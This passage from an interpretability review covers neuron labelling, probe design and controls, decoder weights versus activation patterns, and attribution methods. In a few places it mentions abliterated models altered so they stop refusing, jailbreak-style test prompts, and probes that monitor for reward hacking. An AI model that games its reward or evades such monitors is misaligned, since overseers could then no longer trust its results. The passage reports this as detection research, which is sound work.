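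The reply raises another concern about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron in an expert may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unclear whether this applies to the Goodfire results. Nobody has yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

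A different approach gives separate meanings to strong, moderate and weak activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded unit activations as models processed texts from labelled categories, such as sports or business news. Each unit's activations for a category roughly followed a bell curve, and the most active units' curves for different categories often overlapped little. In one Llama unit, articles about computer chips typically produced activations in the middle of the science-and-technology range. Articles near the top also involved business, and some near the bottom also involved sport or world affairs.

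The researchers then tried to make the models fail on one category while leaving the others intact. In GPT-2, on a task with 14 categories, they chose half of the units in the second-to-last layer. Setting these units to zero cut accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target category and 15 on the others. Setting them to zero only when their activations fell within the target category's range cut accuracy by 78 points on the target category and 1.5 on the others.

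The method was much less precise in Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66 points, compared with 91 when the researchers silenced the units completely. Ranges also can't separate categories whose curves overlap. The results don't transfer directly to MLP neurons, because the "neurons" here are components of a whole layer's output vector. There is less reason to expect each of these components to have its own meaning, as with the numbers in the residual stream.

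Even so, the study suggests that researchers shouldn't assume a moderate activation means the same thing as a strong one, just to a lesser degree. If a label is based on the strongest examples, they need to test it on moderate activations before using it to describe them.

### Judging neurons by their output

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking only at the texts that activate it. Lehky and Sejnowski's network for measuring curvature had already shown that this can miss what a unit contributes. In a transformer, a researcher can read the neuron's output vector directly from the weights, but finding out how that vector affects the rest of the model takes more work.

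In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated output vectors into words with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. It looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, and an automated description based on what activates it didn't mention John.

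The sign matters here too, because this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore contributes "John" by subtracting its output vector. A researcher who looked up only the words that the vector makes more likely would miss "John", which the vector makes less likely.

Some neurons in the Dallas circuit show a similar mismatch. One neuron that helped the model say "Austin" was described as "words ending in 'un'", and a neuron in the "Dallas" group seemed to be mainly about Houston. A researcher would not have guessed either neuron's role in this question from its description.

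Cammarata gives a related reason neurons can look more polysemantic than they are. The *Titanic* neuron sometimes fired on text that seemed unrelated to ships, often because the next word was going to be "boat". An automated tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

Judging neurons by their output has its own limits. The J-lens uses a single average for each layer, so it can be inaccurate in a particular context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt this average, and developed an improved version that mostly discards them. A neuron's output can also be clear when the inputs that activate it aren't. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't tell us whether its activation means the text is about passwords or the Bible. Shone and Dunlap's 1% therefore supports a claim about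 what neurons do to the residual stream, and only indirectly one about what their activations reveal.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which had seemed to be a reason to give up on single neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons even though a person can understand what each one contributes.

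### What counts as one concept

The "John" neuron, which responds to a name shared by two people, represents one concept if we count words and two if we count people. Concept cells in the human brain do nearly the reverse, responding to the same person across pictures and names. In the brain, a neuron that responded to two people only because they shared a name would probably count as representing two people. In a language model, whose task is to predict the next token, it makes more sense to count the shared word as one concept, but this is still a choice about how to count.

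Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what the essay calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last meanings would call them unrelated.

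With enough imagination, one can connect almost any two things. This problem also arose with the neuron for spiders and snakes, which Roy could have called a neuron for frightening animals. Watching a neuron during training, as Cammarata did, is one protection against inventing a connection afterwards. Another would be to give judges pairs of topics from different neurons. If they found connections almost as often as they did for topics from the same neuron, the connections would mean little.

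Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on the choice of concepts, so they group its activations by what the neuron does in the model and treat similarity of meaning as secondary. The judgement then depends less on a researcher's sense of what belongs together, although someone still has to decide how similar two cases must be to count as one mode. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

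The verdict also depends on which texts the researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what was in the data behind the Goodfire results, and suggests testing whether the descriptions still work on unusual inputs, such as nonsense text, prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn as it reads, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that changing the dataset could change a neuron's apparent meaning even with ordinary sentences. A description that predicts a neuron's strong activations in ordinary text could therefore still fail on unusual inputs, where people may most want to know what the model is doing.

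## Training and checking a probe on an artificial network

Training a *probe* reverses the order of labelling a neuron, which starts with the neuron and ends with a property. Researchers first choose a property, such as whether a request to a language model is harmful, and then look for a way to predict it from the activations. A probe is therefore a decoder, often one that combines thousands of them.

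### From labels to a tested probe

Suppose researchers have 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. They run each request through the model and save the activations at one place, such as the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. Then they fit a simple classifier to these activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

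p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the vector of activations, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful requests and low for the others.

The requests used to test the probe should differ in topic and wording from those used to train it. If every harmful request in the collection begins "How do I" and every harmless one begins "Write", a probe can separate them by the first word alone, and it will do just as well on requests held back from the same collection. The test data should also include harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

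Researchers also compare the probe with simpler baselines:

- A classifier trained on the raw text, for example on word counts, shows how far vocabulary alone can go.

- A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights shows how much of the accuracy depends on what the network learned.

- A probe trained on random labels shows how much the probe can achieve by memorising.

### Why the number of bits cannot single out a layer

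Noise in a brain destroys information, so it makes sense to ask how many bits a brain area carries about a stimulus. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the same question has a trivial answer for most artificial networks.

Let S be a sentence, R a layer's activations for the whole sentence, and T a property of the sentence, such as its grammatical structure. The network computes R from S, so by the data-processing inequality, R can't carry more information about T than S does. But activations have no trial-to-trial variability. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle list the activations for every sentence and use the list to look up S from R. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so

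I(T; R) = I(T; S)

Every layer that keeps its inputs distinct therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar, or anything else, as the text does. As with single units, this holds even if the weights are random. Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that a layer keeps its inputs distinct, because vectors drawn from a continuous range are almost never identical.

The argument also overturns the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's predictions give a lower bound on the mutual information:

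I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H_q(T | R) is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A better probe lowers this term and tightens the bound. Someone who only wants to estimate the mutual information should therefore use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

Pimentel and colleagues tried this in eleven languages with BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained some probes to identify each word's part of speech from BERT's activations, and others to do so from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of it and the fastText probe left 0.39, so seeing the context reduced the uncertainty by only another 0.16 bits. In Turkish, the BERT probe did worse than the fastText probe, leaving 0.36 bits compared with 0.23.

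BERT's activations can't carry less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word. The Turkish result shows that a probe trained on a limited number of sentences missed some of the information. BERT scored higher in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study *ease of extraction* instead of the amount of information, and that this needed a better definition.

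### Control tasks and selectivity

A year earlier, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech.

Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for instance. Knowing grammar is no help with this task, so a probe has to recognise individual words and memorise their tags. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

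| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it is far better at memorising. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better with made-up rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Reducing the number of hidden units reliably helped to restrain probes, but dropout, the most popular method, did not.

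Selectivity can change the conclusion of a comparison with an untrained network. A probe with a large hidden layer identified the real tags with 97.1% accuracy from an untrained network and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training. But selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for ELMo, which suggests that the ELMo probe relied less on memorising words.

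Accuracy on a control task seems to depend on the activations as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe itself can learn. In their results, the same type of linear probe scored about 76% on random tags with the untrained network, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. The probe's capacity was the same each time, so the difference must come from how easily it could recover a word's identity from the activations.

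*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same problem with a probe that prompts the language model for the label. This probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. It would rank worst of the probes compared if judged by selectivity, although another test suggested the opposite.

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorising should count against a probe, since learning a language includes memorising words. That objection matters less if the question is whether the network has already sorted words into nouns and verbs, because a probe can learn each word's label separately even if the network hasn't. Researchers can randomise the activations instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent.

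High selectivity does not rule out a confound. The probe that separates "How do I" from "Write" would do very well on the real labels and could do badly on random ones, so its selectivity could be high even though it had learned nothing about harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations "genuinely" encode the property.

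### How many labels a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In the *online* version, Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use the probe's predictions to compress the next one. A label takes −log₂ p bits to send if the probe gives it probability p, so good predictions make the message shorter. They retrain after every block until Bob has all the labels. The *description length* is the total number of bits sent.

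Suppose 1,000 labels are of two equally common kinds. Encoding them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 examples and 0.9 after that, the remaining labels take 0.152 bits each, and the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 examples to reach 0.9, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up predicting equally well, but the property was much easier to extract in the first case.

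Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with real and random parts of speech on ELMo, using probes with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (real / random tags) | Description length in kilobits (real / random tags) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to send. Accuracy doesn't measure the effort of memorising them. A second way of calculating description length includes the bits needed to send the probe itself, and removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save. It left between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer for the real tags, compared with 137 to 481 for the random ones.

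Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Whether ELMo's first or second layer had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random starting point, but the first layer had the shorter description length every time. In a separate set of experiments, description length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. A probe on the first layer of a trained ELMo identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy and a description length of 192 kilobits. When ELMo's weights were random, accuracy was still 95.7%, but the description length rose to 294 kilobits.

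However, Hewitt and Liang's selectivity was higher for the second layer than for the first (with a linear probe, 31.4 compared with 26.0), so selectivity and description length rank the layers in opposite orders. Selectivity rises when words are harder to memorise from the activations, while description length falls when real parts of speech are easier to learn. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on which of these properties matters to the researcher.

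### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information in a way that accounts for the decoder's computational limits. Their motivating example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone else.

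They start by choosing a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear ones. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any decoder in V can achieve when given X, where p is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average any decoder in V can achieve without X. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

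For example, the two light-sensitive cells from the discussion of format together carry 1 bit of mutual information about whether there is an edge between them. If V is the family of logistic regressions, the best of them gives an edge a probability of 0.5 whichever cells are lit, so the usable information is 0 bits. Adding a third unit that responds only when both cells are lit leaves the mutual information at 1 bit but raises the usable information to 1 bit.

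Usable information can therefore increase as a network processes its input, which mutual information can't do. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why extracting features from raw data helps. If the family V is simple enough, researchers can also estimate usable information reliably from limited data, even when there are many units.

The result depends on the choice of V. The usual defence of linear decoders also applies to transformers, because each MLP neuron first computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, much as a linear probe does. Ritchie and colleagues' objection applies too, because a fitted probe can end up with weights that no neuron has.

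In 2021, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky drew on neuroscience to argue that researchers should choose a probe to fit a stated goal. They need a simple probe to test whether the next layer could extract a property in one step, but the most powerful probe available to check that a network has not leaked a patient's identity, since an attacker would use one too.

### Properties the task does not need

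A network may not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in 2021 with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that certain grammatical properties, such as verb tense, did not help with the judgement, but probes could still decode these properties.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, not from the task they learned. In artificial tasks, probes recovered properties from the networks at well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the training data. Training doesn't necessarily remove information that doesn't hurt a network's performance. Researchers who find tense in a layer can conclude that tense is available there, but not that the network learned it for its task.

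Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a direction in the residual stream that separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 language models. Some of these were "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The direction worked almost equally well in these models and in the corresponding models that do refuse, with the area under the ROC curve differing by at most 0.003. A monitor could use the direction to detect harmful requests in either kind of model, but the monitor's accuracy would not indicate whether the model was going to refuse.

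### Transfer and confounds in large language models

Llorente-Saguer's result is also a good example of transfer. With 100 labelled examples of each kind, the direction had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.982. It also worked on three other collections of harmful requests and on harmless requests chosen to be difficult. A probe that had only picked up the peculiarities of one collection would probably fail these tests.

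The direction was less impressive at a threshold suited to practical use, where it caught 79.7% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, only about 7% of the flagged requests would be harmful, because harmless requests are far more common. For the same reason, a selective neuron's firing can be a poor sign of its preferred person.

A high score on a single collection is much weaker evidence. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a forum post about the open language model OLMo, reports that harmful and harmless prompts could be separated before the network was trained. The score may then reflect how the two sets of prompts were written rather than a concept the network learned. The untrained network is therefore a useful baseline, even for large models.

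An activation's position in a sequence can also be a confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers took activations from language models that were writing out their reasoning step by step and copied them into runs where the model answered directly. They trained probes to predict which copied activations would help the model answer correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position.

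The researchers adapted control tasks to deal with this. One control gave every position its own random label, which a probe could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, so that position predicted success as well as before but nothing else predicted it. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 in area under the curve for one model and 0.263 for another. This is good evidence that the probes found something besides position, though another confound could still explain the difference.

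Conditional usable information, described in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), is another way to handle a known confound. It measures how much the activations help a decoder beyond what the decoder can get from another variable. If that variable is a request's first word, the "How do I" probe would score zero.

Controls with random labels can test different things. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses networks trained on formal tasks such as parity, where the network must track whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The researchers shuffled complete sets of labels between sequences. Control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while real probes reached at least 99.97%.

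This makes it unlikely that position or an error in the test explains the high scores. But after shuffling, no rule connects a new sequence with its labels, so even a very powerful probe should fail. The control therefore can't show whether the probe computed parity itself. Using linear probes guards against that better, because the parity of two digits is the same problem as the edge between two cells, and no linear decoder can solve that problem from the raw input.

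A linear probe's failure is hard to interpret because the network might represent the property in a nonlinear form. *Refit the Probe* reports a partial check for this in one group of models where the linear probe did poorly. A probe with a hidden layer generally did even worse (0.525 compared with 0.560 in one case). By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, the information could still be there, but a modestly more powerful probe did not recover it.

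A probe that passes such checks can be useful without showing what the model represents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect reward hacking in real time, which requires only a signal that reliably accompanies it. The claim that the model "knows" it is cheating is stronger, because it also depends on how the model uses the signal.

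### Raw activations, learned features and the model's own answer

Probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's features instead of raw activations have given disappointing results so far, although each feature is meant to stand for one thing. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the two for detecting text about biological weapons. They reported in their Transformer Circuits Thread that features helped in a few situations but added a lot of complexity. They called raw activations a strong baseline that might be preferable where performance matters most.

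In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features as probe inputs in conditions where interpretable inputs should help, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and test data unlike the training data. Probes using these features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. A probe doesn't need interpretable inputs, and a sparse autoencoder's approximation can discard information the probe would have used.

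Researchers can also ask the model directly whether a text is harmful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found this a reasonable baseline when computing time is not limited, though probes could do substantially better with enough training data. The paper also tested "prompted probing", which first gives the model a description of what to look for and then applies a linear probe to the resulting activations. Because the prompt changes the activations, a successful prompted probe shows what the model can compute when prompted, which it may not compute by default.

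### Neurons as detectors

*Sparse probing* limits a linear probe to k neurons, which brings decoding closer to interpreting single neurons. If k is 1, the probe must separate the two groups using one neuron's activation. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used this method to study more than 100 properties in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many properties seemed to depend on combinations of neurons that each responded to several things. The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether a text is in French.

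The neuron in a large network that best separates harmful from harmless texts may do so by chance. Suppose there are 10 texts of each kind and a neuron has nothing to do with harm. The probability that all its activations for one group are higher than all those for the other is 2 in 184,756, so a model with 300,000 such neurons would have about three that separate the texts perfectly. Most of these would fail on new texts, and even a neuron that separates the new texts might respond to a confound.

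Shone and Dunlap avoided this kind of selection by choosing neurons for their meaning. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose each neuron using the passages that activated it most, an automated description of it and an estimate of what it contributed to the output. This required no labelled examples of harmful text. The chosen neurons generally detected such text better than keyword search or a search for similar texts, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

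The neurons' success is better evidence of what they represent than a probe's success would be, because a probe is trained on the labels and can succeed without anyone understanding a single unit. Nobody fitted the neurons to the labels, so a neuron chosen because it seemed to represent harm could succeed only if that impression was at least roughly right.

The classifiers' advantage has several possible explanations. Useful information may be spread over many more neurons than the ones selected, for example if each neuron is noisy and combining several averages out the noise. Perhaps no single neuron closely matches the human category "harmful", so a classifier has to combine neurons for weapons, threats and fraud. Or the classifiers may have learned to recognize the habits of whoever wrote the examples, in which case their advantage should shrink on text from a different source.

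A trained probe may also use activity that hardly affects the model's output. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, but a linear probe can also use the activations in between. If a thousand neurons each shift very slightly for harmful text, the probe can add up the shifts and detect the text reliably, even if the model would produce nearly the same output without those shifts.

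## Reading decoder weights and feature attributions

A unit can have a large weight in a working probe even if it carries no information about the property being decoded. The same is true of *feature attributions*, which are scores for how much each input or internal unit contributed to a model's output. Researchers can therefore be wrong when they conclude from a large weight or attribution that a unit carries the property.

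### A decoder that needs an uninformative unit

Suppose we record two neurons while an animal watches moving dots. Let y be the strength of the motion, positive for rightward and negative for leftward, and let d be a fluctuation in the animal's arousal. Measured relative to their averages, the two responses are

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Here y and d are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit 2 responds only to arousal, so x₂ alone carries no information about the motion. Unit 1 responds to both motion and arousal, and subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves exactly y. The best linear decoder therefore has weights (1, −1). Anyone who ranked the units by the size of their weights would call them equally important.

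Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*, because it improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in another variable. Its weight is not a fitting error, since a decoder that ignored unit 2 could explain only half of the variance in y. For the same reason, Kafashan and colleagues kept untuned neurons in their analysis of the mouse cortex. Age can be a suppressor in medical models. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, a model may still need the patient's age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure with age.

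The uninformative unit can even have the larger weight. In an example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the other has almost none (0.04). The best decoder reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

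How large the suppressor's weight is depends on the noise. For two units of which only the first carries the signal, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the noise correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each unit. In our example, all three are 1, so the ratio is −1. If the units share no noise, the second weight is zero and the problem disappears.

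A unit can also carry information about the motion and still get a weight of zero. This would happen to a third unit, x₃ = y + e, where e is its own noise, because the first two units are already enough to decode the motion perfectly. Similarly, Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when two voxels carry the same signal, a decoder fitted with a penalty on its weights may arbitrarily use one and give the other a weight of zero.

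### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' correction reverses the direction of the model. The decoder combines the responses into an estimate, ŷ. An *activation pattern* instead describes how strongly that estimate is present in each response:

xᵢ = aᵢŷ + remainder

The remainder is the part of the response that is uncorrelated with ŷ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŷ therefore removes it, which leaves

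aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

Since ŷ is a weighted sum of the responses, we can calculate these covariances from the weights. The variance of x₁ is 2, the variance of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share d. With weights of 1 and −1,

Cov(x₁, ŷ) = 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1

Cov(x₂, ŷ) = 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0

The variance of ŷ is 1, so the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only unit 1 carries the motion. The third unit, whose weight was zero, would have a pattern value of 1. For any number of units and decoded variables, the formula is

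A = Σₓ W Σ_ŷ⁻¹

where W holds the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the responses and Σ_ŷ is that of the decoder's outputs.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated 64-channel recordings, where they knew which channels contained the signal. A strong distractor overlapped with the signal in one corner of the grid and also appeared in another corner with no signal. Over 100 datasets, the activation patterns had an average correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The average correlation for the raw weights was 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty used in fitting, and the decoders consistently gave large weights to the corner that contained only the distractor.

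They also analysed a real recording of electrical activity from the scalp of a person resting with eyes closed. They did not know the true answer for this recording, but a plausible one should be smooth, because the physics means that a source in the brain produces a smooth pattern across the scalp. A single source could account almost perfectly for each of the five activation patterns (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but not for the weights (0.27 to 0.56).

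For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with y. A researcher could calculate that covariance without fitting a decoder, and in the simulation this method did as well as the correction. So the decoder improves the prediction, but we learn nothing more from it about which units carry the signal. The correction is more useful when the decoded variable is not known in advance, as with the resting rhythms in the scalp recording.

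An activation pattern can mislead if its decoder is inaccurate. For example, a heavy penalty on large weights pushes our decoder towards using unit 1 alone. Its output is then proportional to y + d, and the activation pattern is proportional to (1, 0.5). Unit 2 now seems to carry the motion, because the decoder has failed to remove the arousal that the two units share. In this case, the weights would have shown more accurately which unit carries the motion. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

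The correction also can't separate variables that occur together, such as colour and ripeness in apples that redden as they ripen.

### Dividing the credit for a prediction

We can also measure how much each unit improves the prediction. In our example, the best prediction from x₁ alone explains half the variance in y, the best from x₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. Unit 2's contribution therefore depends on when we add it, since it explains none of the variance if we add it first and half if we add it after unit 1.

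*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, settle this by averaging over all possible orders:

| Order | Added by unit 1 | Added by unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit 2 first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Unit 2 gets a quarter of the credit although its response is independent of the motion. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict the motion, because x₂ carries information about y once x₁ is known, even though it carries none by itself. Someone already recording from unit 1 could predict the motion much better by also recording from unit 2.

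We now have three correct descriptions of the same two units. The weights (1, −1) describe how to calculate y from the responses, the activation pattern (1, 0) describes which response varies with y, and the Shapley shares (0.75, 0.25) describe how much each unit contributes to predicting y. None of them shows whether the animal's brain uses either unit to judge the motion.

### How attribution methods explain one output

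Attribution methods usually explain a model's output for a particular input. In a trial with y = 1 and d = 2, the responses are 3 and 2, and the decoder's output is 1.

The simplest method uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. A *saliency map* shows the size of the gradient at each pixel of an image. For a linear decoder, the gradient equals the weights. *LIME*, another common method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for many altered versions of the input, so it also recovers the weights if the network is linear.

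Gradients can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Suppose a model's output rises with its input until both reach 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would be lower without the input. *Integrated gradients* deal with this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

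IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the rest. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores for all the inputs always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, a property called *completeness*.

However, the scores depend on the baseline. In the two-unit example, baselines of (0, 0) and (2, 2) both give an output of 0, but the scores are 3 and −2 with the first baseline and 1 and 0 with the second. A researcher's choice of baseline can therefore make the suppressor look either important or irrelevant.

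*SHAP* applies Shapley values to a single output. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in expected output from adding each one. The usual method draws the inputs not yet added from the data without regard to those already known, which gives 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Another method takes the correlations between inputs into account. Learning that x₁ is 3 then raises the expected output from 0 to 1.5, and learning that x₂ is 2 lowers it to 1. In the reverse order, x₂ changes nothing and x₁ raises the expected output from 0 to 1. The averages are 1.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂.

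| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | What would a slight increase in this response do to the output? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −2 | How much of the change from the baseline came through this response? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | The same, from a different baseline |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | 3 | −2 | How far does setting this response move the output from its average? |
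| SHAP, using correlations | 1.25 | −0.25 | How far does learning this response move our expectation of the output? |

The version that uses correlations looks better here, but it can credit an input that the model ignores. If the model's output were just x₁, this version would still give x₂ a score of 1 on the same trial, because x₂ helps to predict x₁. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020, partly for this reason, that SHAP should ignore the correlations. Their argument is convincing if the question is what the model does with its inputs.

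The same methods work for internal units. Researchers treat the activations in one layer as the inputs and the rest of the network as the model. To find the neurons that make a language model score "are" above "is", they can take the gradient of the gap between the two scores with respect to each neuron's activation, then multiply it by how far that activation is from its average. This estimates how the gap would change if they replaced the activation with its average, without running the network again for every neuron. The estimate can be wrong when the activation is far from its average, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Attribution of this general kind helped Arora and colleagues find their small circuits.

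A network can contain suppressors too. One neuron might respond to both plural subjects and formal writing, and a second only to formal writing. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the second neuron can get a large attribution score for the output "are" although it carries no information about whether the subject is plural. The score still correctly identifies a causal effect, because changing that neuron alone would change the output. The subtraction is part of the network, whereas a weight in a fitted probe describes only the probe.

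### Tests of attribution methods

In an influential early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If an attribution depends on what the network has learned, this should change it. Plain gradients changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed much the same. Those maps mostly showed edges in the image, which a simple, untrained edge detector could have found.

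A method that fails this test can't explain what the network learned, but the test is easy to pass. Our decoder's gradient passes because it would change completely if we replaced the decoder's weights with random numbers, yet it gives unit 2 as large a score as unit 1.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can answer simple questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if one feature increased. They considered methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

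The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose model A's output equals its input, while model B's output rises three times as fast until the input reaches 1, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 when the input is 0, and 2 when it is 2. With a baseline of 0, any attribution method that satisfies completeness must therefore give an input of 2 the same score, 2, in both models, even though a slightly larger input would raise A's output and lower B's.

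Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens generally. If the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, two models can get the same score for an input while behaving in any two different ways near it. No rule that uses only the score can therefore be guaranteed to tell those behaviours apart better than random guessing. The gradient does not have this problem if the question is about a small enough change to the input.

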